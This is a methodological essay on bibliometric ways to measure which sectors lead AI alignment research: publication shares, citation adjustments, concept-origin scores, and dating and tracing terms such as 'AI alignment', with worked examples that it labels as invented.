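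AI-written papers could inflate such numbers too. The three conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, while their acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%. Accepted papers therefore grew roughly in step with submissions, and anything that makes papers easier to write will probably add to the count. If one sector uses AI to write more than the others do, its share of publications could rise with no change in its research. Suppose universities produce 65 of every 100 papers, then start getting three papers out of work that used to make two, while the other sectors' output stays the same. The universities' share would rise from 65% to 74%. The conference data do not separate papers by how they were written, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the growth came from AI writing. Counting several papers from one team on one experiment as a single project would reduce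 this inflation.

### What the conferences leave out

The same data contain only five papers on model organisms (AI models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it), two on AI welfare, and nine on control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. With five papers, reassigning one to another sector changes a sector's share by 20 percentage points, so the data can't support any claim about who leads on these topics.

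The totals are small partly because the count leaves out workshop papers, forum posts and lab web pages. The classification also assigns each safety paper to only one of 17 topics. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model able to introspect might help people judge its moral status, but a classifier limited to one topic could reasonably file their paper under interpretability. The totals therefore understate even the work that the conferences published on these subjects.

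A sector's share of all papers depends mostly on the larger topics. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) account for 73% of the 2,328 papers. A sector could therefore lead on every small, new topic with little effect on its overall share.

Funders are also easy to miss because they are seldom listed as authors. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder appears in 10.

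Some organisations choose to publish little. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early count of the field, noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its work unpublished for security reasons.

### Why other counts give other totals

| Count | What it covers | Total | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 conference count | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 safety papers | Lead organisation, or any affiliation |
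| Strauss and colleagues | Six universities and five companies, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 safety and reliability papers | Each institution, by its share of the authors |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) | Posts and papers on three labs' websites | 378 items, not only safety | The lab that published the item |
| ETO's *AI safety* | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 safety articles | Any author's organisation |

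Strauss and colleagues counted 795 safety and reliability papers from universities and 383 from companies. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the counts fell to 438 and 255. The universities' count fell by 45% and the companies' by 33%, presumably because the universities' papers had more co-authors from outside the study. The adjustment raises the companies' share of the combined total from 33% to 37%.

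That share covers only 11 organisations, none of them nonprofits, and all six universities are American. The adjusted figures add up to 693 credits for 1,178 papers, which suggests that about two-fifths of the credit belongs to co-authors elsewhere. If the total includes that credit, the companies' share is about 22%. Even this is approximate, because the two raw counts add up to exactly 1,178. Full counts include a paper once for each group, so they would add up to more than the number of papers if any paper had authors in both groups. Either each joint paper was assigned to one group or the 1,178 includes some papers twice.

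*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures what fraction of a lab's published output is about safety, whereas publication share measures what fraction of all safety papers come from the lab. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab publishes 20 papers in one year, 10 of them on safety, and 80 the next, 20 of them on safety, while everyone else publishes 90 safety papers each year. Safety falls from 50% to 25% of the lab's output, but the lab's share of all safety papers rises from 10% to 18%.

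*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. It found that safety was a falling share of Anthropic's output and a rising share of OpenAI's. Comments on the forum version raise two serious problems. The search covered Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog, so it missed safety posts. Labs also publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't know what share of all their research is safety. The author accepted the first point and planned a new version, but a wider search can't solve the second problem.

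The largest total comes from ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026. It counts 11,829 safety articles from the United States, or 21% of the world's, which implies a world total of about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024. The conference count for the same years is 585. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier update, gave about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. ETO's totals are so large because it defines safety broadly and counts journals and preprints, not just three selective conferences.

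ETO credits an organisation with every article that has at least one author from that organisation. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles, with 646, and the most productive company has 363. The top ten companies include IBM, with 241, and the engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This ranking may be right for a definition that includes the reliability of industrial systems, but it is a poor guide to alignment and does not show that Bosch matters more than Anthropic.

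A sector's share of alignment papers should also be compared with its share of all AI papers. Stanford HAI found that, excluding papers with unknown affiliations, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. If academia produced 68% of alignment papers by the same method, that would show only that its share of alignment research is similar to its share of AI research overall.

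### What volume can and cannot settle

Despite these problems, publication counts have advantages over expert opinion. The code, instructions and results for the conference count are public, along with the model's reasoning for each paper. A critic who thinks the lead-organisation rule is unfair to companies can change it and run the count again, which would be much harder to do with an expert's impression of who matters. The count also covers every paper the conferences accepted, including about 1,700 papers that experts might never have read because they came from outside the well-known safety organisations.

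Publication counts can refute some claims, such as the claim that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic write most of the safety research at the leading conferences. The three labs appear on at most 232 of the 2,328 conference papers, or about 10%, even under the counting rule that favours them most. No plausible number of missed affiliations would raise that share to a majority.

But volume may follow an agenda that somebody else set. Suppose a sector publishes $n$ papers and other sectors publish $m$. Each of the first sector's papers then leads people elsewhere to write $k$ papers that they would not otherwise have written. If those people come from outside alignment, the first sector's share is

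$$P = \frac{n}{n + m + kn}.$$

With $n = 20$ and $m = 100$, raising $k$ from 0 to 4 lowers the sector's share from 17% to 10%, even though the sector has caused other sectors to write 80 papers. If the followers would otherwise have written different alignment papers, the total stays at 120 and the share stays at 17%.

Splitting the count by topic and year recovers some of the lost information. In the conference data, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest safety topic in 2023. If labs had published most interpretability papers before then and universities most of them afterwards, that would be weak evidence that universities were following the labs. Both might have been responding to the same new models, and conference dates can lag the first public version of a paper by many months.

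## Counting citations and finding the work that introduced an idea

Citation counts come closer to measuring influence than publication counts do, because a citation shows that somebody else at least noticed a paper, while publication shows only that its authors worked on a problem. The simplest method is to add up the citations to each sector's papers, using one of the rules for dividing credit among co-authors.

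### Totals and averages

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, grouped by the funders named in their acknowledgements. The last column of the table shows each group's mean multiplied by its number of papers.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Share of all citations |
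|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 (10%) | 86 | 304 | 22% |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 (51%) | 44 | 171 | 64% |
| None found | 19,820 (40%) | 10 | 49 | 14% |

Public and nonprofit funders lead in total citations, and industry leads in citations per paper. These rankings are more reliable than the citation figures behind them, because the mean citations per paper imply a total of 6.7 million, while the study reports collecting about 2.3 million.

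The study's headline figure is that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers from a five-year period have at least $h$ citations each. It was 570 for industry-funded papers and 893 for papers with other funding, so a paper in the second group needed more citations to count as high-impact.

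The ratio also tends to fall as a group grows. Suppose that in each of two groups, 10% of papers have at least 1,000 citations and 5% have at least 2,000. If one group has 10,000 papers, its h5-index is 1,000, or 10% of its papers. If the other has 40,000, its h5-index is 2,000, or 5%, even though its papers are just as well cited. The medians and means are better evidence that industry-funded papers attract more citations, but funding doesn't predict a single paper's citations well. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives under 2%.

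Funding is also different from employment. A university paper with a company grant counts as industry-funded, while a paper by a company's own staff may list no funder. Two earlier studies grouped papers by the authors' employers instead of by funder.

Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, compared about 72,000 university papers, 1,500 company papers and 3,800 joint papers published since 2012. Company papers averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers 70 and university papers about 17. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, counted citations over the five years after publication and found that, among conference papers from 2015, those by industry teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth. Both studies cover AI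 as a whole and papers from 2022 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about alignment research today.

### Skew, field, year and self-citation

Most papers receive few citations and a handful receive thousands, which makes averages unstable. When Färber and Tampakis removed Google's papers, the average number of citations per company paper fell from 83.6 to 41.3. Without the three companies that produced the most AI research, it was 24.3, not far above the universities' 17. The medians were much closer throughout, at 4 or 5 for the reduced company groups and 3 for universities. Companies had an advantage, but a few firms accounted for most of the gap in the averages.

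Percentiles limit the effect of a few famous papers. Färber and Tampakis sorted all the papers into six classes, from the bottom half (1 point) to the top 1% (6 points), and averaged the points for each group. A random set of papers would score 1.91. University papers scored almost exactly that, company papers 2.34 and joint papers 2.67, so joint papers ranked first by percentile even though company papers had the highest mean.

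Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others. One common adjustment divides a paper's citations $c_p$ by the average for papers from the same field and year:

$$n_p = \frac{c_p}{\bar{c}_{\text{field, year}}}.$$

Analysts can divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A 2023 paper with 60 citations then scores 1.5 if the average is 40, and a 2025 paper with 15 scores 2.5 if the average is 6. This works badly for small alignment topics. If a topic has five papers in a year, with 5, 5, 5, 5 and 180 citations, the average is 40 and the most-cited paper scores 4.5. It could never score more than 5, because its own citations raise the average. An idea that starts a new topic can also raise the citations of every paper in it, and dividing by the topic's average then removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Ranking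 alignment papers against all machine-learning papers from the same year is safer.

Larger teams and better-known authors also attract more citations. Using about 149,000 papers, Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, the authors' seniority and previous citations, field and year. On their logarithmic scale, the adjustment reduced industry teams' citation advantage over academic teams from 0.263 to 0.184, and joint teams' advantage over academic teams from 0.488 to 0.326. About two-thirds of each advantage remained, although Liang and colleagues write at one point that the joint teams' advantage disappears.

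Self-citation needs stricter treatment here than in most citation studies. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that 11.2% of the citation links in OpenAlex joined papers with an author in common. Removing those links still leaves citations between colleagues who have never written together, and a large lab can produce many of them. These citations don't show influence on other organisations, so the analyst should remove them too. A lab with 500 citations, 300 of them from its own staff, would then have 200 left. It would rank below a university group with 300 citations, 40 of them internal, which would have 260.

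The remaining citations are most informative in a table of citing sector by cited sector. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams favoured other industry teams' papers more than academic teams favoured academic ones, and called this an "industry bubble". Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers in all three of their groups disproportionately cited papers from the same group, but that this tendency was weakest among industry-funded papers. The results may differ because one study sorted papers by employer and the other by funder. An alignment study should therefore calculate its own table.

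### Scoring the source of an idea

A sector's total includes citations to surveys, software and datasets, so it doesn't show whose ideas other researchers took up. To learn that, the analyst has to pick an idea, find its source and count the citations to that source.

King, Downey and Weld (2020), in *High-Precision Extraction of Emerging Concepts from Scientific Literature*, proposed a score for doing this automatically. They assumed that a single paper introduces or popularises each concept, and that later papers on the concept mostly cite that paper. Fang and Evans adopted the score. For a term $t$ and a paper $p$, it is

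$$S(p,t) = \log(f_t^p + 1)\cdot\frac{f_t^p}{f_t},$$

where $f_t$ is the number of papers that contain the term and $f_t^p$ is the number of those that also cite $p$. The fraction rewards a paper that most users of the term cite, and the logarithm keeps a paper with two citations out of two from beating one with 600 out of 700. The term's own concept score is the highest $S(p,t)$ that any paper achieves.

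King and colleagues illustrate the pattern with BERT, a language model from Google. Of the 678 papers in the network for that term, 603 cited the same central paper, for a score of about 5.7 with natural logarithms. For "unseen class", a general phrase in machine learning, 113 of 415 papers cited the central paper, for a score of about 1.3.

Fang and Evans calculated scores for 1,665,729 one-word and two-word terms in titles and abstracts. They treated the 362,282 terms that scored above 0.5 as concepts, and a stricter cut-off of 2 left 19,193. They then used three alternative rules to name the concept-introducing paper:

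1. The paper with the highest score for the term.
2. The five papers with the highest scores.
3. The earliest paper containing the term that later received at least three citations from papers that also contain it.

The first rule selects the paper that users of the term cite most often, whether or not it came first. King and colleagues checked the central papers for their 100 top-scoring concepts and found that 95 had introduced the concept. But those were the clearest cases, including methods such as BERT whose inventors announced the name in a paper. The rule will probably be less accurate for alignment ideas that began in a forum discussion.

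Fang and Evans also list ten randomly chosen concepts with the papers that each rule selects. The first and third rules select different papers for "quasimap", "fragrance ingredient" and "move morphable" (the software's shortened form of "moving morphable"). For "move morphable", the earliest paper has the second-highest score, so the top-five rule includes both candidates. For "fragrance ingredient", the earliest paper is about testing ingredients for contact allergy, and the highest-scoring one sets out criteria for safety evaluations. The phrase is an ordinary description, and neither paper obviously introduced an idea.

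### An originator and a populariser

Suppose a nonprofit publishes a workshop paper in March 2023 on "overseer drift", its term for AI monitors becoming more lenient over a long task. Eleven months later, a frontier lab demonstrates the effect in a large experiment. By the end of 2025, 200 papers have used the term. The table lists the five highest-scoring papers. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

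| Paper | Sector | Citations from the 200 papers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large experiment, 2024 | Frontier lab | 120 | 2.88 |
| Survey, 2024 | University | 50 | 0.98 |
| New method, 2024 | University | 40 | 0.74 |
| Second experiment, 2025 | Frontier lab | 36 | 0.65 |
| Original paper, 2023 | Nonprofit | 30 | 0.52 |

The lab's score, for example, is $\log(121) \times 120/200 = 2.88$. The choice of rule decides which sector gets the credit:

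| Rule | Frontier labs | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top five, with equal credit | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Earliest with three citations | 0% | 0% | 100% |

King and colleagues' original version favours the lab even more, because it counts only papers published after the one it scores. If 40 of the 200 papers appeared before the lab's experiment, the lab's fraction rises from 120/200 to 120/160 and its score from 2.88 to 3.60.

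The result under the third rule can depend on a single citation. Suppose a university student had already used the term in a 2021 forum post, and the analyst has found two papers that use the term and cite the post. The post is one citation short. If a better search finds a third such paper, all the credit moves from nonprofits to universities. A study that relies on a standard database will probably never have to decide whether to credit the post, because the database won't include it.

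All three rules also require the source to contain the term. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, identified 880 foundational papers in physics and found that 78.8% of them did not have the field's later catchphrase in their title or abstract. Other people had usually supplied the name. If alignment resembles physics, a search of titles and abstracts will often credit whoever named an idea, or the first person to use somebody else's name for it, rather than whoever introduced it. Searching the full text helps only if the source uses the term somewhere.

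An analyst should apply at least the first and third rules and read the papers those rules select. When the two rules agree, the credit to a sector is fairly secure, provided the idea had no earlier name. When they disagree, as in the invented case, the nonprofit has the better claim to originating the idea and the lab to getting it adopted, and averaging the two results would hide that difference. Neither rule can correct for authors who cite the wrong source, as some do for methods in interpretability.

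### When an idea becomes too familiar to cite

Few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for this pattern, in which an idea becomes so well known that people stop citing its source. The same could happen to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure its success. Researchers who expect every reader to know the term may not cite anyone for it.

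Meng and colleagues tried to measure the missing credit by using a statistical model to find catchphrases in the full text of physics papers and match each phrase to its foundational papers. They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used a phrase but cited none of its foundational papers. On average, the foundational papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The ratio was 8.8 for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. These figures describe famous discoveries, and Meng and colleagues call the estimates for individual papers provisional because the method works on whole topics.

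The chance that a paper using the phrase would also cite the source fell by about 20% over 20 years. It also tended to be lower for topics that papers mentioned more often (a correlation of −0.61), but had almost no relation to how many citations the topic had (0.02). Citation counts are therefore likely to understate the influence of the ideas that spread most widely. A comparison of sectors based on these counts would probably underrate whichever sector supplied the field's basic vocabulary.

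Much of the credit goes to other works, such as reviews and textbooks. In the examples that Meng and colleagues traced, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited a work that cited the foundational paper. An analyst can trace these indirect citations too. In the overseer-drift case, suppose 68 of the 200 papers cite neither the nonprofit's original paper nor the lab's experiment, but 35 of the 68 cite the university survey. If the survey cites the nonprofit's paper as the source, the nonprofit has 30 direct citations and at least another 35 indirect ones. Indirect citations are weaker evidence, because someone may cite a survey for a different chapter, so they belong in a separate column.

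One of Merton's own papers seems to have escaped obliteration. In *Tracing scientific influence*, Scharnhorst and Garfield (2010) followed the citations to his 1968 paper on the "Matthew effect", the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than obscure ones for the same contribution. They collected every citing article in the Web of Science, sorted the journals into fields by hand and plotted the results by year.

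The paper had received 741 citations in 368 journals by June 2009. For more than 30 years it mostly received fewer than 20 a year, but the number rose sharply after 2002, when citations to a paper of that age would normally be falling. Sociologists cited it first. From the mid-1970s, a growing share of the citations came from the new field of science and technology studies, and after 2004 physicists who worked on networks began to cite it regularly. About 260 of the journals cited it only once, so the yearly figures for most fields are tiny.

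Scharnhorst and Garfield counted only articles that cited the paper, and they didn't read those articles systematically to see whether people's reasons for citing it had changed. They also couldn't tell how many other articles mentioned the Matthew effect without a reference. These hidden citations may have been growing just as fast.

The method suits alignment well if the analyst sorts citing papers by sector instead of by field. This separates sources that nonprofits cited before labs did from sources that labs cited first. The Matthew effect is a reason for caution about the result, because if a famous lab and an obscure nonprofit publish the same idea, the lab will probably collect more citations.

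### Links between forum posts

When one LessWrong post links to another, the site records a "pingback" and lists the linking post beneath the linked post. An analyst can count pingbacks in place of citations for posts that academic databases omit, using either these lists or a download of the forum.

Pingbacks work best for comparing posts on similar subjects from the same forum and year. Even then, the analyst has to remove authors' links to their own work. In a ten-part series where every part links to all the earlier ones, the author generates 45 pingbacks even if no other reader is interested. Newsletters and lists of recommended reading also create links in bulk, so the analyst needs to count those links separately.

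Pingbacks and citations in papers can't sensibly be counted in the same total. A link takes seconds to add, no reviewer asks for missing ones, and forum authors link to definitions, jokes and old arguments as freely as to research. Ranking posts against other posts and papers against other papers shows how each stands in its own setting, but the top 5% of posts may still have had much more or much less influence on research than the top 5% of papers.

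Pingbacks also give a poor comparison of sectors. A paper on arXiv or a lab's web page receives none, even if 100 LessWrong posts link to it, because it isn't on the site. Sectors that publish elsewhere will therefore seem to have little influence on the forum. The analyst can fairly compare how often forum authors link to each sector by extracting every outgoing link from the posts and counting links to papers, lab pages and other posts in the same way. To find out whether researchers elsewhere took up an idea from the forum, the analyst still has to check the references in their papers.

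### Reading the sentence around a citation

A researcher may cite a paper because it supplied the research question, because its code was useful, or because leaving it out would look rude. A citation count weights all three equally, but a reader can often tell them apart from the sentence around the citation.

Two datasets that Fang and Evans used sort citations into six purposes: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison and future work. Courtesy citations mostly fall under background, but so do some citations that readers need. A citation for use is better evidence that a paper mattered to the researchers citing it, but it doesn't always show that the paper set their agenda. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's software library for machine learning. A researcher can use PyTorch for a project that Meta had no part in suggesting. Citations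 for motivation and extension are closer to evidence of agenda-setting.

Reading the citations can change the result a great deal. For example, an analyst might read every citation to the two main papers on overseer drift and record the main purpose of each.

| Chief purpose | Lab's experiment | Nonprofit's original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Background or courtesy | 70 | 12 |
| Use of data or code | 35 | 3 |
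| Motivation or extension | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 120 | 30 |

The lab has four times as many citations overall, but the two have equal numbers of the citations that bear most directly on what people chose to study.

The first drawback is the time that coding takes. In the larger of the two datasets, which covers research on language processing, papers mentioned each work they cited about 1.36 times on average. At that rate, the 150 citations in the table would mean coding about 204 passages. If two people each spent three minutes on every passage, one idea would take about 20 hours of work in total. A language model can do it much faster, but people should still code a random sample to check its results. The sample should include enough citations from each sector to show whether the model treats a famous lab's papers differently.

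Full-text analysis also covers fewer papers. Fang and Evans had full text for 13.7 million of the 228 million papers in Semantic Scholar, or about 6%. Only 3.2 million of those had the standard section headings needed to work out where each citation appeared. Coverage should be better for alignment because so many of its papers are on arXiv, but the missing papers may still come disproportionately from one sector.

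Fang and Evans also developed a test that needs only reference lists. They class a paper's citation of a source as foundational if the paper also cites more of the later works that cite the source than of the earlier works the source cites. If the paper cites neither, they class the citation as generalising, which often means that its authors used the source as a tool. In their data, papers that introduced concepts tended to have a higher share of foundational citations than other papers. But the test depends on complete reference lists, so it will misjudge an alignment paper whose predecessors and followers were mostly forum posts.

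Even a careful reading reveals only the reason that authors chose to give. People often write the introduction last, and a group that finished its experiments before the lab's paper came out may still present that paper as its motivation.

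## Dating a term's first use and tracing its spread

Researchers usually keep using an idea's name after they stop citing its source, so counting the documents that contain the name can detect influence that citation counts miss. The method also works on forum posts and lab web pages, which often have no reference list.

The analyst ends up with a date for the term's first use, which is the earliest document found in which the term has the sense under study, and a curve for each sector showing how quickly people there took the term up. The procedure has seven steps:

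1. Fix the sense. Write down in one sentence what the term has to mean for a document to count.
2. List the variants: spellings, verb forms, short forms such as "mech interp" for "mechanistic interpretability", and any longer phrase that people may have shortened.
3. Search backwards for the first use, and open the original documents.
4. Remove documents that use the words in another sense.
5. Count the remaining documents by sector and year. Each document counts once, however often the term appears in it.
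6. Divide each count by the sector's total output that year.
7. Compute the adoption lag, the time between the term's first use in one sector and a fixed level of use in another.

The first three steps need a lot of reading, even for a term as familiar as "AI alignment".

### Dating "AI alignment"

"Aligned" can describe either a whole system or a match between a machine's goals and human values, and "AI alignment" can name a field of research. These senses have different first uses, so at least three dates are defensible unless the analyst specifies a sense.

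The match between goals and values has the earliest date of the three. In *Of myths and moonshine*, published on Edge.org on 14 November 2014, the UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a machine's utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, might not match human values. The essay calls for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" and uses the phrase "the value alignment problem". Quanta Magazine's interview with Russell, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), brought "provably aligned" to a wider public the following April, so anyone who found only the interview would date his use five months late.

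Those five months matter because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started using the word during them. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein on 23 December 2014, 39 days after Russell's essay. The announcement quotes their definition, under which a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals is "aligned with human interests" or simply "aligned".

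The agenda itself is easy to misdate. MIRI's *Revisions* lists three versions. Soares and Fallenstein edited the text in June 2015 for a book, then renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* on 15 July 2016. The book came out in May 2017, so anyone who dates the agenda from a citation of the chapter will be more than two years late.

A PDF of *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) on MIRI's website still has the original title, but it is probably the June edit rather than the December text. It cites work from 2015, and its introduction calls a theoretical understanding "important" where the announcement's quotation has "necessary". The definition of "aligned" is the same in the PDF and the announcement, so its December date is fairly safe. The PDF also uses "alignment" as a noun on its own, in a remark about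 "issues relevant to alignment in particular", but the announcement doesn't quote that passage, so the noun may date from six months later than the adjective.

The name of the field is harder to date. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defined it as the research topic of developing advanced machine intelligences that produce good outcomes in the real world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote the page for Arbital, an online encyclopedia that closed to new development in 2017. Arbital's pages had no dates, but a mirror of the site lists this one as created on 26 March 2015 and last edited on 27 January 2017. The LessWrong copy is dated 17 February 2025 because LessWrong's team moved Arbital's public pages there that month (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, 2025).

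Even people involved in this history have been confused by it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, misread the Arbital page's date and corrected himself after someone pointed out that the page predated his own use of the term.

The mirror dates the Arbital page to March 2015, but it has only the 2017 wording, so it can't show when the page first used the phrase "AI alignment". The page links to a "List of Value Alignment Topics", which suggests that Arbital may once have used Russell's longer phrase for the whole field. The Internet Archive didn't capture the page until late 2017. An analyst could look for a saved revision from 2015, starting with LessWrong's edit history. Until one turns up, the analyst should date the phrase to "between March 2015 and January 2017".

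Yudkowsky credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem", but Shapiro and Shachter had already written about "value alignment" in a 2002 paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Few people cited the paper, and it is unknown whether Russell had read it. The analyst should report 2002 as the first use of "value alignment" and 2014 as the start of its spread, because nothing suggests that the 2002 paper led anyone else to use the phrase.

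It is also unclear whether MIRI took the word from Russell. MIRI could have changed its research agenda's title within thirty-nine days, even though that is very little time to write an agenda. MIRI had already influenced Russell, since the 2009 edition of his textbook cited Yudkowsky on the risks of advanced AI. Russell may have taken the problem from MIRI, and MIRI may then have taken the problem's name from him. Dated drafts of the agenda would help settle this, but a larger corpus wouldn't.

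The term's later spread also went partly through private channels. Christiano has recalled an email thread in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested replacing "AI control", the name Christiano was using, with "AI alignment". Christiano renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment between 2016 and 2018. A search of published documents would find the new name but not Bensinger's suggestion.

Institutions then adopted the term. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the forum opened in beta in July 2018 and launched officially in October, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum. OpenAI created an alignment team, and DeepMind published papers on alignment. Team names and job titles show that the labs took up the word, but dating when they did requires the earliest document from each lab that uses it. In July 2025, *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduced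 AAAI's call for papers for a special track on AI alignment at its 2026 conference. The call came more than ten years after Russell's essay and 23 years after the paper by Shapiro and Shachter.

### Counting the right sense in two sectors

The same post shows why the fourth step is necessary. Language Log used Google to estimate how many research documents contained the word "alignment" in any sense. The estimate fell from 1.2 million for 2015–2019 to 967,000 for 2020–2024. To allow for changes in the size of the index, Language Log also counted documents containing "results". For every 100 of these, there were about 95 with "alignment" in the earlier period and 54 in the later one. The word became much less common by this measure while AI alignment was growing. Google's totals are rough, but the main problem is that they include other senses of the word. Biologists align DNA sequences and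 engineers align machine parts, and both groups far outnumber alignment researchers.

Search results for a distinctive phrase such as "emergent misalignment" need little filtering. For an ordinary word, the analyst can require a second word nearby to filter out unrelated uses. When Robert Losee, an information scientist, counted papers on attention deficit disorder, he accepted "ADD" only in documents that also contained "attention", then read several to check that they were about the disorder. For "alignment", the second word might be "values" or "goals".

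The analyst also needs to check a random sample from each sector, because the share of false matches can differ between sectors. Suppose a search finds 100 documents from labs and 100 from universities. If 90 of the lab documents use the term in the intended sense but only 60 of the university documents do, the labs have 50% more relevant documents, even though the search counts are equal.

The next step is to count the papers that use the term, by sector and year. These invented counts are for a term that both sectors first used in 2021. Each paper belongs to one sector, and "all papers" means all of that sector's alignment papers.

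| Year | University papers with the term | All university papers | Share | Lab papers with the term | All lab papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 200 | 1% | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 2022 | 6 | 300 | 2% | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| 2023 | 18 | 450 | 4% | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| 2024 | 48 | 600 | 8% | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| 2025 | 120 | 800 | 15% | 22 | 100 | 22% |

Every year, more university papers than lab papers use the term, but it appears in a larger share of lab papers. The raw count better shows where a reader is likely to come across the term. The share is better for comparing how readily the two sectors took it up, since universities publish five to eight times as many papers and would use almost any term more often.

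Dividing the number of documents that use a term by total output only works if both counts come from the same corpus. An analyst who includes lab web pages in the first count but only arXiv papers in the total will inflate the labs' share. The search should also cover the same part of every document, such as the title and abstract or opening paragraphs, because a 40-page paper has many more chances to mention a term than a short post.

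For the last step, let $F_a$ be the year of the term's first use in sector $a$, and let $T_b(\theta)$ be the first year in which its share in sector $b$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. The adoption lag from $a$ to $b$ is

$$L_{a \to b} = T_b(\theta) - F_a.$$

With a 5% threshold, the lag from labs to universities is $2024 - 2021 = 3$ years, and the lag from universities to labs is $2022 - 2021 = 1$ year. A sector normally takes some time to reach any threshold, so a positive lag in one direction doesn't show which sector was first. The analyst has to compare the lags in both directions.

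The result also depends on the threshold. At 2%, the lag from labs to universities falls to one year, and at 15% it rises to four. If the threshold is ten papers instead of a share, universities reach it in 2023 and labs in 2024, so the order reverses. The analyst should choose the threshold before seeing the counts and then show the results for several others.

Small samples add another source of error. The labs' 8% in 2022 comes from four papers out of 50, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 19%, so labs may not have passed the 5% threshold that year. Requiring a sector to stay above the threshold for two consecutive years makes it less likely that its adoption of the term will be dated too early.

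### Published methods for tracing language

All of this starts with a term that somebody has already noticed. Another approach is to look for every new combination of words and see which ones last. Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, describes Arts and colleagues (2025) as tracking new word combinations and their later reuse. In a simple version, let $N_p$ be the set of word pairs that appear together for the first time in paper $p$. The paper's reuse score is

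$$U_p = \sum_{(v,w) \in N_p} m_{vw},$$

where $m_{vw}$ is the number of later papers that contain both words. If a paper is the first to combine "reward" with "tampering" and 80 later papers contain both, that pair adds 80 to its score. Adding up the scores by sector shows whose new combinations other people went on to use.

Many new pairs arise by chance. In *Don't follow the leader*, Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) applied a related measure to about 250,000 physics abstracts. They counted the pairs that appeared first in each paper, and used a statistical test to exclude those that could easily be coincidental. The top 0.1% of physicists by h-index scored about ten times as high as everyone else. But scores also rose with the number of papers a physicist had published, which suggests that a comparison of sectors should use the average per paper as well as the total.

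Counting word pairs captures every new combination, including those that never caught on. Wu objects that keyword methods can go wrong when a word has several meanings and often miss deeper relationships in meaning. For example, someone who describes an old idea in new words will seem original. The start of the corpus also causes errors. If the data begin in 2015, papers from that year will get credit for many pairs that were already common in 2014, so the first few years should serve only as a baseline.

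When an old word takes on a new meaning, the word's first appearance doesn't date the change. In *Follow the Leader*, Soni, Lerman and Eisenstein (2020) developed a way to find the documents that lead such a change and applied it to 2.4 million computer science abstracts and 3.9 million American legal opinions.

For each collection, they trained one language model on the oldest 500,000 documents and another on the newest 500,000. These were simple models that learn which words tend to appear near each other. Soni and colleagues compared each word's closest neighbours in the two models and kept the 1,000 words that had changed most. They then scored every use of a changed word $w$ by the words around it:

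$$r = \sum_{c} \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(c \mid w)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid w)},$$

where $c$ runs over the nearby words. Suppose "values" is eight times as likely to appear near "alignment" in the new model as in the old one. It then adds $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ to the score. If "protein" is only a tenth as likely, it subtracts about 2.3. A document's score is that of its most advanced word, compared with other documents from the same year.

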